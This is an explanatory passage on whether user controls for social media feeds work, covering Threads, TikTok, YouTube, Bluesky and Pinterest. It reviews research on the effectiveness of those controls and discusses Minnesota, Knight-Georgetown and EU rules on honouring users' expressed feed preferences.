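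A request can also keep affecting the feed after it expires. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told users that engaging with a lot of the requested content should teach the main algorithm to keep showing it. Someone who asks for football during a tournament and taps on plenty of it may therefore still see it a month later. A request for *less* of something probably fades more easily, because it produces few new taps for the ranking to learn from. PPC Land noted at the launch that Meta hadn't explained how it weighs requests against other signals, how it handles conflicting ones or what happens when they expire.

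Other platforms have tried similar tools. TikTok has had topic sliders since 2024, and in 2025 it added keyword filters that also catch synonyms, so a filter for "remodeling" covers "renovation". In late 2025, Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* reported that YouTube was testing a prompt called "Your Custom Feed", in which people type what they want. Elon Musk had also announced that X users would be able to ask X's chatbot, Grok, to adjust their timelines. Bluesky users can switch to feeds that other people have built, so they can replace an outdated description without writing a new one.

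### Do people use the controls, and do they work?

Meta's announcements give no figures for how many people use these tools or how much their feeds change. Social Media Today predicts, without data, that hardly anyone will use Your Algorithm because people want convenience. Tech and Social Cohesion is more hopeful, citing CTRL-Rec, a 2025 study by Micah Carroll and colleagues in which people who typed requests reported more satisfaction and control than people who had only menus or sliders.

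The two views are compatible, since people can enjoy a control in a study and never open it at home. Barua and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people rarely discover settings outside the feed, and that those who use them gradually forget to return to them. Their own simpler version followed the same pattern, even though they had introduced it to participants in person and paid them to take part.

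The evidence on effectiveness is older and rather discouraging. *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 Mozilla Foundation report, covers a test of YouTube's controls. Barua and colleagues cite it as evidence that negative feedback had limited impact, which is partly why Compass removes unwanted videos itself. They also cite a 2025 study by Julie Vera and Sourojit Ghosh on controlling unwanted TikTok content as part of the evidence that shaping a feed with such controls takes a lot of work. A 2023 Panoptykon Foundation report describes a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked for "less of this" more than 100 times and still received distressing medical posts. One person's experience can't show how common this is, and platforms may have improved their controls since.

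A button can also change more than the person intended. When someone taps "Not Interested" on a recommended Instagram post, Meta says it will stop showing that author's posts there and try to demote similar ones. If our reader taps it because of one alarming headline, they may miss other work by that reporter that they would have liked.

In 2018, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues described a placebo effect in which people can be more satisfied with a feed because it has settings, even if the settings do nothing. Asking people whether a control works is therefore not enough to find out. A platform could measure the control's effect by applying a random half of requests immediately and the other half a day later, then comparing what the two groups saw during that day. Repeating the comparison after a month, with people whose requests had stayed in force, would show whether the effect lasted.

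Platforms can also learn from people who never open a settings page. Pinterest surveys some of its users about what they find helpful or inspiring and trains its ranking on the answers. Most users then don't have to do anything, but Pinterest has to guess what they want from other people's answers.

### What lawmakers would require

Some lawmakers want to make platforms follow users' requests. The *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act*, a bill introduced in the Minnesota House of Representatives in February 2024, would have required ranking systems to favour content that complied with a user's "expressed preferences". It defined these as a "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous indication" of what the user wants. The bill would have barred platforms from inferring these preferences from viewing time, comments or shares, or obtaining them through a manipulative interface.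 It would also have let users mark, within two clicks, whether a post complied with their preferences.

The bill's definition is strict. A request for "unbiased news" may be freely given and considered, but it is neither specific nor unambiguous. A platform could ignore the request because it doesn't meet the definition, and the people who have the most trouble describing what they want would then get the least protection. A cautious platform might instead remove anything that could violate the request. Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, raised this concern about excessive removal in committee, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. He also argued that the bill would infringe on free speech. The bill's sponsor, Zack Stephenson, replied that it differed from laws that courts had struck down.

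The bill also set no time limit on a preference and didn't require platforms to check whether users still held it. The button for marking posts could have helped, since it collects the same kind of correction as Compass does, but users would have had to remember to press it.

Minnesota's current statute requires less. Under section 325M.33, platforms must explain how they assess users' expressed preferences and how much weight these have in the ranking, but they don't have to follow the preferences. An amended version, which also requires platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages, takes effect on July 1, 2027.

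The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) would require more than disclosure. Platforms would have to let users state their preferences "expressly and unambiguously" and take all reasonable steps to make recommendations consistent with them. The bill counts settings, search queries and prompts as information that users have provided, so a sentence typed to a chatbot would qualify. Legislators have introduced versions of the bill in both chambers in Minnesota and in the Illinois Senate, and parts of it in the Alabama House, according to the institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*.

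The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that people who choose to hide something, or to see more of it, too often notice no change. A legal duty to follow such requests could fix that when the request is clear and the platform has ignored it. It would help our reader less, because nobody can check whether a platform has followed a request as vague as "unbiased news".

Other rules give users a much simpler choice. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. A Dutch court has ordered Meta to make that option easy to find and to keep it on once users choose it, and called switching them back a "dark pattern". *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta began letting American teenagers opt out of Instagram's algorithm in December 2026 under a legal settlement. Users can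 make such a choice without putting anything into words, and it's easy to check whether the platform has respected it, but they can't use it to ask for calmer news.

Minnesota's 2026 law bars platforms from showing children under 16 feeds based on personal information, but it doesn't count a request made "during the current session" as personal information. A 14-year-old could apparently ask for science videos this afternoon and get them, but the platform couldn't use that request next week. This keeps old requests from shaping the feed after they become outdated, but the child has to remember to ask again each session.

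Section 325M.33 could also supply some of the missing evidence on whether controls work. It requires platforms to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including how it affected the amount of content people viewed that they have said does or doesn't match their preferences. Platforms that never ask users for their preferences would have little to report about this effect.
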